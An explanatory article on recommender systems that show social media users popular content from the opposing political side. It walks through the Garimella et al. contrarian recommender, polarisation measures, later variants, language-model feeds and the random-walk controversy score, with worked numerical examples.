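# Recommending popular sources from the opposing political side to reduce polarisation on social media

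## Filter bubbles, polarisation and the case for showing users the other side

Most social media platforms fill a user's feed with posts that the user is likely to click on, like or share. Critics have argued since about 2011 that this practice leaves people with a narrow range of political views and drives the two sides apart. Some computer scientists have proposed reducing this polarisation by changing the recommender system, the software that picks and orders the posts. The system would add content from the opposing side, favouring accounts that many people on that side already endorse.

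An endorsement graph maps who retweets whom. In the days after the 2016 US presidential election, a Twitter user who retweeted only left-leaning accounts would have been well inside one of the graph's two clusters. The other cluster had its own leading accounts, which many right-leaning users retweeted. The recommender shows the left-leaning user an article that one of these accounts has shared. *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content on Social Media* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built along these lines. For one user far to the left, it suggested a story from Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy-minded site, with the headline "Clinton Recount Effort Debunked Before it Even Began". This is an unflattering example, but it shows that a source can be popular on its own side without being careful or fair.

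### How an engagement-based feed works

Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, so the order of posts largely determines what people see. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, platforms usually gather candidate posts, estimate from a user's past behaviour how likely that user is to engage with each one, and rank the likeliest first. Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube uses expected watch time. X's published code for its For You feed similarly scores posts by combining the predicted probabilities of several kinds of engagement. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that, in the version released in January 2026, these predictions replaced hand-engineered features in ranking posts.

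Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform counts a reply as worth two likes. Our left-leaning user has a 10% chance of liking a post from a friendly account and a 4% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.18. A post from a conservative account, with a 1% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.07 and lands far down the feed. Politics isn't part of the formula, but an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. If the conservative post is provocative enough to raise the chance of a reply to 10%, it scores 0.21 and goes to the top. An engagement-based feed can therefore hide the other side or show its most irritating posts.

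Platforms rank posts by engagement because they can see immediately whether a user engaged with a post, whereas nobody has a good way to tie a single post to a distant goal such as the user's long-term satisfaction. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry and partisan content, but it also risked strengthening echo chambers.

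### Who does the narrowing

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), Pariser described the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build for each user. The best-known example is Pariser's own Facebook feed. Pariser, a liberal, had deliberately befriended conservatives, but noticed one day that their posts had disappeared. According to WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, this happened because Facebook had tracked which links Pariser clicked on, and these were mostly progressive ones and cat videos.

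Either Facebook's ranking or Pariser's own choices could explain why conservatives disappeared from his feed, and the field's terms exist largely to distinguish these causes. An echo chamber is a closed media space in which people hear their own views amplified and seldom hear them rebutted. The term leaves the cause open, as the Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* points out. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. Selective exposure is people's own choice of sources that agree with them. Homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people, also affects what people see before any ranking begins, because a person whose friends are nearly all liberal will have a liberal feed in whatever order the posts appear. *Diversity maximization in social networks* (Gionis, 2018) describes a cycle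 in which users' choices shape personalisation, which then influences their next choices.

The remedy depends on whether the algorithm or the user is filtering out opposing views. If the algorithm has hidden views that a user would gladly read, a better algorithm can bring them back. But a user who has chosen to avoid those views may ignore a recommender that supplies them. The evidence points more towards users' choices. The Reuters Institute's review found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis, and it attributed the echo chambers that do exist mainly to self-selection by a small partisan minority.

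That weakens the original diagnosis more than it weakens the proposal. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, accepted that social media does not seem to be a main driver of polarisation at the country level, but argued that it could still be a useful place to intervene to reduce it. A feed designed for this purpose would need to be judged by its effects on people, which is difficult because researchers use "polarisation" to mean quite different things.

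### Three things called polarisation

Structural polarisation means that the endorsement graph splits into two sides, with many links within each side and few between them. This is a property of the network, regardless of what the people in it think or feel.

Issue polarisation, which some authors call ideological polarisation, is the distance between people's opinions on policy. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, give it a simple mathematical form. They place each person's opinion on a scale from −1 to +1, take its distance from the average opinion, square that distance and add up the results:

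P = Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

Here zᵢ is the opinion of person i and z̄ is the average opinion. Four people who all agree score 0. Two at −0.5 and two at +0.5 score 1, and two at each end of the scale score 4.

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. It can grow without any change in opinions. The University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization* observes that two people may hold nearly the same views on taxes and immigration and still think each other selfish or a threat.

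A person can change on one of these measures but not on the others. A Democrat who accepts a recommendation and starts retweeting a conservative economist on housing has moved towards the other side on the endorsement graph, but her views on taxes and abortion may be unchanged, and she may like Republicans no better. Someone who never retweets may feel warmer towards Republicans after some months of reading a conservative columnist, without changing how he would vote. A researcher who looked only at the graph would count the first person as a success and miss the change in the second.

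Deciding which change is worth having is partly a question of values. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) consider disagreement a normal part of democracy that becomes a problem when it turns into hostility towards the other group. They link that hostility to political intolerance and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for some of these links.

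### Measuring feelings and reading effects

The standard measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks people to rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees, where higher is warmer and 50 is neutral. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points.

*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, reports that the average gap between US partisans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Their trend line through all the surveys rises by 5.6 points a decade, or a little under 0.6 points a year. Dividing an experiment's effect in points by this annual figure converts it into years of the national trend. Almost all of the growth comes from increasing dislike of the other party. In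 the University of Arizona's figures, warmth towards one's own party barely changed between 1978 and 2024 (70.7 to 70.1), while warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6.

Part of the fall probably reflects the move to online surveys, because people who fill in the questionnaire themselves rate the other party roughly 6 to 8 points lower than people who face an interviewer, as Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) explains. Among people who spoke to an interviewer, the 2024 average was 26. Good Authority also warns against reading a low score as hatred, and suggests that many respondents have party leaders and activists in mind rather than ordinary supporters. Boxell and colleagues compared twelve wealthy democracies and found that the gap shrank in six of them. Countries where more people started getting their news online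 did not see clearly larger increases, which weakens the case that the internet is mostly to blame.

Experiments often report their results in standard deviations instead of points. This means dividing the change by the typical spread of people's answers, so that results from surveys with different scales can be compared. The standard deviation of the US thermometer gap was 26.7 points in 1978, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on that measure would be about 2.7 points.

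Researchers estimate an intention-to-treat effect by comparing everyone they assigned to a treatment, including people who ignored it, with everyone in the control group. The estimate usually understates the treatment's effect on people who take it up, but it is a good guide to what a platform would achieve by offering the treatment to everybody.

The same effect can seem larger or smaller depending on the measure used. Stray and colleagues tested several alternative feeds and reported that an index of affective polarisation fell by an average of about 0.03 standard deviations, which sounds negligible. The same feeds narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees, equivalent to roughly two and a half years of the American trend.

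### Two predictions about contact with the other side

Social psychology gives reasons to expect both that recommending sources from the opposing side will reduce polarisation and that it will do harm. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) wrote down both hypotheses before they paid Twitter users to follow accounts that retweeted the other side.

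The prediction that showing users the other side will reduce polarisation comes from the contact hypothesis. It holds that people who rarely have good experiences with members of another group rely on stereotypes about them. Meeting members who don't fit those stereotypes weakens them and makes compromise easier. A large body of research supports this, but nearly all of it concerns people who meet in person. Contact on social media is much more limited, because users can't see the faces or hear the tones of voice that can keep an argument from escalating, and reading a senator's posts isn't really the same as meeting the senator.

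The prediction that seeing opposing views will increase polarisation rests on motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one likes its conclusion. On this account, a reader who comes across an unwelcome message looks for objections to it, and in doing so rehearses the reasons for the view they already hold. They end up more committed to that view, and the other side seems further away than before, which researchers call a backfire effect. Much of the early evidence came from survey experiments that corrected factual errors, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and two later studies failed to reproduce the effect. Seeing opposing views can therefore harden a reader's position, but it does not always do so.

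The preference for popular sources is relevant to both predictions. Bail and colleagues note that political elites are considerably more polarised than the general electorate, and that some readers may resent them for being elites. A famous partisan could confirm the stereotype that contact is supposed to weaken, and give a hostile reader plenty to argue with. An obscure moderate might do better in both respects, but it could be hard to persuade users to read one. Users may also scroll past the recommendations, in which case nothing would change.

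### From the filter bubble to an automated recommender

In 2011, Pariser himself suggested a fairly modest remedy, which was that Facebook could add an "Important" button beside "Like" and build the feed from a mix of the two. Brooke Gladstone, who was interviewing him for WNYC, objected that this would mean asking Facebook to engineer people's view of the world. Pariser replied that Facebook was already doing so, based on one very narrow variable.

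An early tool that addressed the political divide directly was a browser widget by the researcher Sean Munson and colleagues, which measured the slant of the news a person read. Garimella and colleagues report that its users were willing to change their views slightly once they saw their own bias. More tools followed around the 2016 US election, including the Wall Street Journal's Blue Feed, Red Feed, launched in May of that year. Nieman Lab described it as a side-by-side view of how liberal and conservative sources on Facebook covered divisive subjects. According to IRE, an association of investigative journalists, a source entered the red feed if most of the articles people shared from it counted as "very conservatively aligned" in a large 2015 Facebook study, and the blue feed used the equivalent rule for liberal sources. Rendrd's *Liberal and Conservative Facebook Feed Comparison Reveal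 Potential Algorithm Bias* (2016) reports that the tool also selected for popularity, since a post needed at least 100 shares and its source at least 100,000 followers. The Journal itself appeared in neither feed because Facebook users across the spectrum shared its articles. Any tool that looks for sources with a one-sided audience will tend to leave out the outlets that both sides read.

PolitEcho was a response to the shock of the 2016 US election result. Its makers, at a small liberal arts college in New Jersey, wrote on the PolitEcho project page that their Facebook feeds had pointed to a Clinton landslide. Their browser extension gave each of a user's friends a political score, based on the news stories the friend liked and shared, and then compared the friends with the news feed. In principle this could separate homophily, which makes the list of friends lopsided, from filtering by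 Facebook, which makes the feed more lopsided than the friends. PolitEcho only measured the problem. Escape Your Bubble, another extension from late 2016, tried to reduce it with stories that people chose by hand. It inserted them into the Facebook feed and marked them as coming from outside the user's political viewpoint (Sharp, *How Do I Burst My Political Filter Bubble?*, 2017).

These projects were small, and some did not last. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Blue Feed, Red Feed* (2021) dates the Journal's last update to 2019, and the same directory lists PolitEcho as "killed by Facebook".

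Garimella and colleagues wanted to recommend opposing content without hand-picking it. Their recommender uses records of who retweets whom and who shares which links, so in principle it works in any language and on any two-sided controversy. It also produces a different list for each user. Earlier research had mostly studied how to present opposing views, partly because simply displaying them could put people in a bad mood. The new system was meant to choose which opposing items to show, by weighing how far an item is from the user's own side against how likely the user is to accept it. The ultimate goal was to find articles that people disagree with but still enjoy reading.

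## How the recommender chooses opposing content

The recommender that Garimella and colleagues described in 2017 turns a stream of tweets into a personal list of articles. It uses retweets to place each user on one side or the other. It then gives every article a position based on who shared it, without analysing the opinions in the article, so an article counts as conservative only because conservative users shared it. Finally, it ranks the articles in five ways and merges the rankings.

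### From tweets to two sides

The designers first define a topic as all the tweets that match a search. For their test, they collected 6.2 million tweets with the hashtag #USelections from 9 to 12 November 2016. They then built the endorsement graph by linking one user to another if the first had retweeted the second at least five times. This threshold was meant to filter out noise, since a single retweet can be casual or sarcastic, while five suggest a habit. It left only 6,764 users and 9,896 links, or about one and a half links per user. The graph also excludes people who read the news without retweeting it.

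The threshold makes it harder for the recommender to change the graph. A new link would appear only after our left-leaning user had retweeted the same conservative account five times, so retweeting a single recommended article would not add one.

A standard program called METIS then searches for the division of users into two groups that cuts the fewest links. On a divisive topic these groups should match the two sides of the argument, because people mostly retweet those they agree with. But the program always returns two groups, even if the public is split in three or hardly split at all. The designers acknowledged in an earlier paper, *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2016), that their measure of controversy applies only to disputes with two sides.

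The articles come from the same tweets. The candidates are the 10,210 news stories, blog posts and opinion pieces that users had shared at least five times.

### Scoring users and articles

The designers treat each side's high-degree nodes, the accounts retweeted by the most users, as that side's authoritative sources. They use a random walk to measure how far a user is from these accounts. The walk starts at the user, moves to a random account that the user retweets, then to a random account that this one retweets, and so on until it reaches one of the right's high-degree nodes. The expected number of steps is the user's distance from the right, ℓˣ(u). They calculate the distance from the left, ℓʸ(u), in the same way.

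The user polarity score compares these distances with everybody else's:

ρˣ(u) = the fraction of users v for whom ℓˣ(v) > ℓˣ(u)

ρʸ(u) = the fraction of users v for whom ℓʸ(v) > ℓʸ(u)

ρ(u) = ρˣ(u) − ρʸ(u)

Suppose our left-leaning user is nearer to the right's leading accounts than 15% of users are, and nearer to the left's than 90% are. The user's score is 0.15 − 0.90 = −0.75. Someone with the same percentage for both sides scores 0.

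The inequality signs here are the reverse of those Garimella and colleagues printed. Their formula counts the users with shorter walks than u, so a user very close to the right's leading accounts would get a ρˣ near 0. Their explanation of the formula gives the same user a value near 1, and the version above follows the explanation. The error also appears in the 2016 paper. It is fairly harmless because, apart from ties, reversing both inequalities only flips the sign of every score, and the choice of which side is positive is arbitrary.

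A score of −0.75 describes the user's position relative to other people tweeting about the election that week, not how left-wing the user's opinions are. Even in a discussion among moderates, somebody could score close to −1.

An article's score is the average of its sharers' scores:

ρ(i) = (1/|Uᵢ|) Σ ρ(u), summed over the users u in Uᵢ

Uᵢ is the set of users who shared article i. If three users with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 share an article, it gets the average, 0.7. Articles can get the same score despite differences that would matter to a reader. An article that centrists share scores about 0, and so does one that the two extremes share in equal numbers, perhaps because it angers one side.

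### Estimating what a user will accept

Since users may ignore an opposing article, the designers estimate an acceptance probability by counting what similar users did with similar content:

p(u, i) = Nₑ(ρ(u), ρ(i)) / Nₓ(ρ(u), ρ(i))

Nₑ is the number of times users with u's polarity endorsed content with i's polarity, and Nₓ is the number of times they were exposed to it. Exact scores rarely repeat, so the designers group them into buckets. The 2016 paper used ten equal buckets between −1 and +1, so our user falls in the bucket from −0.8 to −0.6. To use invented numbers, if users in this bucket saw 2,000 strongly conservative posts and retweeted 10, the acceptance probability for such posts is 0.5%. If they also saw 2,000 posts from near the centre and retweeted 60, the probability for those posts is 3%. Everyone in the bucket gets the same estimates, whatever their individual tastes.

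The retweet data do not record who saw what, so in 2016 Garimella and colleagues assumed that users see everything posted by the accounts they follow. Users actually see less than that, so Nₓ is too large and the probabilities come out too low. A second error raises the probabilities for opposing content, because the users counted as exposed to it chose to follow someone on the other side and are probably more receptive than the typical partisan.

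The 2016 paper tested the estimates by using them to predict which users would retweet each other on ten controversial topics. The median AUC was 0.79, meaning the model gave a real link a higher probability than a non-existent one about 79% of the time. A method that counts shared neighbours scored 0.60, and the best of the other methods scored 0.71. The result is respectable, but a model can predict most links in a divided network by guessing that people will retweet their own side, so the test provides much less evidence about which opposing article a user would accept.

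Adding the acceptance probability also steers recommendations away from the most famous accounts. The 2016 system suggested new links between users, instead of articles, to lower a controversy score for the whole network. When it ignored acceptance, its suggestions on Obamacare included a link from Mitt Romney to Barack Obama, whom he had just run against in an election. The designers then multiplied each link's expected benefit by its acceptance probability. A link that would lower the score by 4 units and has a 5% chance of acceptance (an expected reduction of 0.2) therefore ranks above one that would lower it by 10 units but has a 1% chance (0.1). The new suggestions, such as a link from a gun-control organisation to a conservative radio host, were more plausible.

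Including the acceptance probability shifted the recommendations from national leaders to activists and commentators who were still well known. The median number of followers among the suggested accounts fell from 50,729 to 36,160, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The linked users also had more in common, as the overlap between their retweeters rose from 0.029 to 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

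### Five rankings of the same articles

In 2017 Garimella and colleagues focused on individual users instead of the whole network, and on articles instead of accounts. They dropped the multiplication and ranked the articles on each of five factors separately.

The *fall in user polarity* ranking takes articles that the opposing side's high-degree nodes have shared and orders them by how much they could reduce the user's polarity score. For example, again with invented numbers, if our user at −0.75 starts to endorse a leading conservative commentator, their walks sometimes go straight to the right's high-degree nodes. They might then be nearer to the right than 60% of users and nearer to the left than 85%, for a score of 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25. If they instead endorse a little-known blogger who retweets the commentator, a walk needs an extra step to reach those nodes and may go elsewhere, so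 the score might be 0.40 − 0.87 = −0.47.

The designers measure an article's exclusivity to each side by dividing the number of users on that side who shared it by the number on the other side who did. If 60 users on the right and 3 on the left shared an article, its ratio for the right is 20. An article shared by 600 users on the right and 200 on the left has a ratio of only 3, despite having ten times as many sharers on the right. Ranking by this ratio therefore favours articles that circulate almost entirely within one side. The ratio is undefined when nobody on the other side has shared the article, so a working system needs a rule for that case.

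The ranking by *acceptance probability* puts the articles that the user is most likely to endorse first. People mostly retweet their own side, so these articles will often come from the user's own side, and this ranking tends to conflict with the previous two.

*Topic diversity.* A program called TagMe identifies the people, places and organisations mentioned in the user's tweets and shared articles, and in each candidate article. The recommender compares the two sets using cosine similarity, which is 0 when they have nothing in common and 1 when they match in the same proportions, and ranks the least similar articles first. A user who constantly tweets about health care would see articles on other subjects near the top, which adds variety but may include articles that don't interest the user.

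*Item popularity.* Each article gets the highest number of retweets that any single tweet containing it received, and the most retweeted come first.

The recommender uses source popularity to calculate the fall in user polarity and item popularity in the last ranking. These two measures can favour different articles. If a famous conservative commentator shared a local news report that hardly anyone retweeted, the report would qualify for the polarity ranking but do badly on item popularity. An unknown blogger's post could go viral and top the item-popularity ranking, but it would be missing from the polarity ranking unless a high-degree node on the opposing side had also shared it.

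The designers favour popular sources because connecting a user to an authoritative source on the opposing side reduces the polarity score most. This claim is about the network's structure, and the 2016 paper supports a related claim with a theorem about links between high-degree nodes. The designers favour popular items so that users receive content that is "popular and, likely, of good quality". This assumes that readers tend to make good content popular, and the recommender has no separate measure of quality to check that assumption.

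The designers' measure of item popularity also has some odd effects. An article in one tweet with 5,000 retweets ranks above an article in a hundred tweets with 200 retweets each, although the second was retweeted four times as often. A single celebrity can therefore lift an article to the top, so item popularity partly reflects source popularity. The measure also includes retweets from both sides equally. For our left-leaning user, an article retweeted by thousands of progressives ranks as high on item popularity as one retweeted by thousands of conservatives.

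### Merging the rankings

The five factors have different units: a change in a score, a ratio, a probability, a similarity and a number of retweets. The designers avoid adding these up by using only each article's position in each ranking. They look for the final order δ that has the smallest total distance from the five rankings L₁ to L₅, with a weight wᵢ for each:

φ(δ) = Σ wᵢ d(δ, Lᵢ)

The distance d is the Spearman footrule, the total number of places the articles move between one order and the other. Between ABC and BAC, A and B each move one place and C doesn't move, so the distance is 2. Between ABC and CBA, A and C each move two places and B doesn't move, so the distance is 4.

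The designers tried two sets of weights. The contrarian setting gives 60% of the weight to the fall in user polarity and exclusivity together, and the acceptance setting gives 60% to acceptance probability alone. In both, the other factors share the remaining 40% equally. For example, the recommender might choose among three hypothetical articles: A, a hard-line column shared by a leading conservative account; B, a heavily retweeted conservative story; and C, a mild piece from near the centre.

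| Factor | Ranking | Contrarian weight | Acceptance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in user polarity | A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Exclusivity | A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Acceptance probability | C, B, A | 0.133 | 0.6 |
| Topic diversity | B, A, C | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| Item popularity | B, C, A | 0.133 | 0.1 |

The order ABC is at distances of 0, 0, 4, 2 and 4 from the five rankings. With the contrarian weights its total is 0.133 × (4 + 2 + 4), or about 1.33. The same calculation for all six possible orders gives these totals:

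| Final order | Contrarian weights | Acceptance weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | **1.33** | 3.0 |
| B, A, C | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| A, C, B | 2.80 | 3.6 |
| B, C, A | 2.93 | 2.2 |
| C, B, A | 3.20 | **1.4** |
| C, A, B | 3.73 | 2.8 |

The contrarian setting puts the hard-line column first, and the acceptance setting puts it last. With equal weights, ABC and BAC would tie at 2.0. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the choice of weights, which also determines how much popularity counts. The two factors that involve popularity carry about 43% of the weight in the contrarian setting and 20% in the acceptance setting.

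Three articles have only six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so a computer can't try them all for a realistic pool. The designers cite a technique from *RankAggreg, an R package for weighted rank aggregation* (Pihur, Datta and Datta, 2009), which describes software written to combine lists from genetics experiments. The software searches for a good order using either cross-entropy or a genetic algorithm. Some articles are also missing from some rankings, since the fall in user polarity covers only what the opposing high-degree nodes shared. *Comparison of Different Ranking Methods in Protein-Ligand Binding Site Prediction* follows one convention for missing items, which is to cut each list off at its top k items and treat anything missing as number k + 1.

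Using positions instead of amounts ignores how large the differences between articles are. An article with 10,000 retweets ranks one place above an article with 9,999, and would also rank only one place above an article with 50 if no other article came between them. An article with almost no chance of acceptance can still win on the other factors, whereas multiplying by the acceptance probability, as in 2016, would have given it a very low score. This helps explain how the contrarian setting could suggest an Infowars story to a user far to the left. For the same user, the acceptance setting chose an article about electing the president by national popular vote, which a Democrat would probably have welcomed in November 2016. The designers wanted something between the two, and they asked users about both kinds of article in a survey that 93 people answered.

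### Variants that treat distance and popularity differently

*Exposing Twitter Users to Contrarian News* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2017) describes a public demonstration of the recommender, built by the same team. It kept the five factors and covered eight controversies, including the Baltimore riots and the protests over the murder of the Russian politician Boris Nemtsov. Visitors saw the retweet network as a map in two colours. When they clicked on an account, three recommended articles appeared beside three random ones, and a pop-up showed how much each factor had contributed to a recommendation. Visitors could also see which part of the network had shared an article. These features made the recommendations easier to inspect, but the designers still set the weights for the factors.

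Lahoti, Garimella and Gionis (2017), in *Joint Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Learning Ideological Leaning on Twitter*, gave users more control. They started with 6,391 people who had tweeted about gun control, abortion and Obamacare, and made one table of how many accounts each pair of users both followed and another of which news sites each user shared. Matrix factorisation is a way of summarising large tables with a few numbers per row and column. Here it gave every user and every site two numbers, x and y, which serve as coordinates on a plane. The angle of the line from the origin to that point gives the ideology, and its length gives the popularity:

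ideology = arctan(y/x) / (π/2)

popularity = √(x² + y²)

A site at (3, 1) has an ideology of about 0.2, on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and a popularity of about 3.2. A site at (6, 2) has the same ideology and twice the popularity. For news sites, the ideology scores had a correlation of 0.83 with existing ideology ratings, and the popularity scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of tweets about each site.

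Users set one tolerance for ideology and another for popularity. The system then draws articles at random from a bell curve around the user's position, so the most likely picks are close to the user's ideology and about as popular as what the user already reads. This reverses the 2017 recommender's preference for the other side's most popular sources. A committed liberal who chooses a narrow ideological tolerance will almost never see anything conservative. Lahoti and colleagues argued that giving people information and choice is a better way out of the filter bubble than technical fixes that ignore users' biases. They only sketched the recommender and did not test it on users.

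*PrCP* (Badami, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2018) offers a similar control for systems that predict ratings. Each user sets a "discovery factor" between 0 and 1, and the system moderates extreme ratings of divisive items before learning from them. One stated goal was to avoid guiding users towards the most popular items. In a simulation with 50 users and 200 items, users began to see items from the opposing group, which an ordinary recommender had never shown them, but the error in predicting their ratings rose nearly sixfold.

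In *Cross-Cutting Political Awareness through Diverse News Recommendations*, Paudel and Bernstein (2019) also worried about popularity, criticising most recommenders for promoting well-known "blockbuster" items. They looked for unfamiliar articles that users would not find completely disagreeable. In *Random Walks with Erasure*, Paudel and Bernstein (2021) set out the full method and argued that labelling whole outlets as left or right is too crude. For example, the Daily Telegraph is a conservative newspaper that backed Brexit, but supporters of remaining in the EU eagerly shared its report that Nigel Farage had called a Leave campaign pledge on health spending a mistake. The method therefore estimates a separate position for each article from the people who shared it during a particular campaign.

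The recommender finds articles through short random walks. Each walk goes from a user to an article they shared, then to another user who shared it, and then to something else that this second user shared. The system erases some of the walks on arrival and sends them back to the start. In the basic formula, it erases 90% of the walks that end on the user's own side. For an article on the opposing side, the proportion erased equals the article's similarity to the user, so an article with a similarity of 0.6 keeps 40 walks in every 100. The formula alone would favour the opposing articles least similar to the user, but because the walks are short, they only reach articles shared by somebody with overlapping tastes.

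On Twitter data from the 2016 US election, the Brexit referendum and the 2017 German election, the method recommended a wider range of positions than two other random-walk recommenders in five out of six tests, with little loss of accuracy. But it did not solve the popularity problem. In the US data, the accounts it recommended averaged 437 endorsers, compared with 434 for an ordinary random walk. Paudel and Bernstein acknowledged that they had not yet tested the method on live users. They measured accuracy by hiding 30% of each user's past activity and checking whether the system could recover it, which rewards a recommender for predicting what people would have shared anyway.

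### Language models in place of retweets

More recent systems judge a post by its text. *The Ranking Effect (2025)* mentions one by Kolluri and colleagues in which a language model classifies posts so that people can reorder their feeds in real time according to 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Unlike the 2017 recommender, text classifiers can assess a new post by an unknown account before anyone has retweeted it.

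Stray and colleagues tested alternative feeds during and after the 2024 US election, using language models for several tasks previously done using retweets. In the Diverse Approval feed, a small model that the team had trained on 31,359 hand-labelled posts first identified political and social content. It agreed with the human labels on 89% of a separate set of posts. GPT-4o-mini then rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging each post would be to an average Democrat and to an average Republican. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower rating determined its priority. These ratings are somewhat like an acceptance probability, but they are a model's estimates of how partisans would react, not records of what partisans did, and the team did not systematically check them.

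Another feed, Challenging Stereotypes, also addressed users' acceptance of opposing content, by treating a post's source and message separately. GPT-4o estimated the positions posts took on nine subjects, including abortion, immigration and Donald Trump, and the system compared these with each user's survey answers. It looked for posts where the user would agree with the source but not the message, or with the message but not the source. For example, a liberal might see a post by a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. The 2017 recommender did not make this distinction because it judged an article only by its associations, not its content.

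The model also screened posts for outrage-bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan framing, so this feed did not need retweets as a sign of quality. The Infowars story would probably have failed this screening. Popularity still influenced which accounts the system considered. The team asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest sources and, on X, added a sample of accounts with large followings. Fox News, The Hill and Politico were among the sources that supplied the most top-scoring posts.

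A third feed, Add News, drew on 95 outlets that two rating organisations considered reliable. It gave left-leaning and right-leaning outlets a quarter of the weight each, and moderate outlets half. It used a language model to turn posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picked news that closely resembled what the user had recently been shown. The 2017 recommender's topic ranking instead put the least familiar subjects first.

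Language models favour certain kinds of content when they choose posts directly. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences (2026)* found that, even with a neutral instruction, the share of news and social-concern posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts that models recommended than among those they passed over. The models also favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. A designer who asks a model to pick good articles from the other side may therefore get the angrier ones, even if retweets play no part in the selection.

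## The network mathematics behind favouring popular sources

In a 2016 paper, Garimella and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for favouring popular sources. They modelled a divided network and proved that, if only one link can be added, linking the two sides' most popular accounts reduces controversy the most. The proof is sound, but the reduction depends almost entirely on the popularity of the account that does the retweeting, rather than the account it retweets. The argument therefore gives little support to recommending a famous conservative to an ordinary liberal.

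### The random-walk controversy score

The proof uses a measure called the random-walk controversy score (RWC), which Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017) describe in full in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*. They split an endorsement graph into two sides, X and Y, and identify the high-degree nodes, or hubs, on each side. A random walk starts from a random user on a randomly chosen side and follows links until it reaches a hub on either side. If the discussion is divided, nearly all the walks that end at X's hubs will have started in X. If it isn't, they are about equally likely to have started on either side.

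RWC = P(X|X) × P(Y|Y) − P(Y|X) × P(X|Y)

P(A|B) is the probability that a walk started on side A, given that it ended at one of side B's hubs. Suppose that 90% of the walks ending at the left's hubs started on the left, and 80% of those ending at the right's hubs started on the right. RWC is then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70, which simplifies to 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 because the products cancel. RWC is 1 when no walk crosses over, and 0 when the side where a walk ends is unrelated to the side where it started.

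The RWC score detects controversy fairly well. Garimella and colleagues tested it on 20 Twitter hashtags, half of them controversial, and it separated the two groups better than the four other measures they tested. Tweets about the 2010 US midterm elections scored 0.77, while retweets about two New York sports teams scored 0.34. However, RWC measures how divided a discussion is, regardless of how important the subject is. A dispute between meat-eaters and vegetarians on National Fried Chicken Day scored 0.393, more than the 0.332 for a hashtag about the burning of black churches.

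### Two stars and one new link

For the 2016 paper, Garimella and colleagues revised the score so that a walk no longer stops at a hub. At each step it follows a link with probability α, and otherwise jumps back to a random user on the side where it started. Over a long time, the walk spends a stable share of its steps at each account. If r(X→Y) is the share that a walk from side X spends at side Y's hubs, then:

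RWC = [r(X→X) − r(X→Y)] + [r(Y→Y) − r(Y→X)]

They then imagined a network in which each side is a star, with a hub that endorses nobody but is endorsed by every other user on that side. No links join the two stars. They asked which single new link would lower the score most.

Suppose the stars are very large and α is 0.85, a common setting for this kind of calculation. A walk that jumps back to its own side almost always lands on an ordinary user, and from there it moves to the hub with probability 0.85. The hub has no outgoing links, so the next step is always a jump back. If the walk spends a share h of its steps at the hub, it spends 1 − h at ordinary users, which gives:

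h = 0.85 × (1 − h), so h = 0.85 / 1.85 ≈ 0.459

Neither side's walk ever reaches the other side's hub, so the starting score is 2h, or about 0.919.

Now suppose the left's hub endorses the right's hub. For every step the left's walk spends at an ordinary user, it spends 0.85 steps at its own hub and 0.85² = 0.7225 steps at the right's hub before jumping back. With the step at the ordinary user, these add up to 2.5725, so the left's walk contributes (0.85 − 0.7225) / 2.5725 ≈ 0.050 to the score. The right's walk still contributes 0.459, because the new link runs only from left to right. The total is about 0.509.

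If the left's hub instead endorses an ordinary user on the right, the walk needs one more step to reach the right's hub. It spends 0.85³ ≈ 0.614 steps there for every step at an ordinary user on the left, and the score is about 0.533. A link from an ordinary user makes almost no difference, because there are so many ordinary users that few walks pass through any one of them.

| New link | RWC | Fall |
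|---|---|---|
| None | 0.919 | – |
| Hub endorses opposing hub | 0.509 | 0.410 |
| Hub endorses ordinary user on the other side | 0.533 | 0.385 |
| Ordinary user endorses opposing hub | 0.919 | 0 |
| Ordinary user endorses ordinary user on the other side | 0.919 | 0 |

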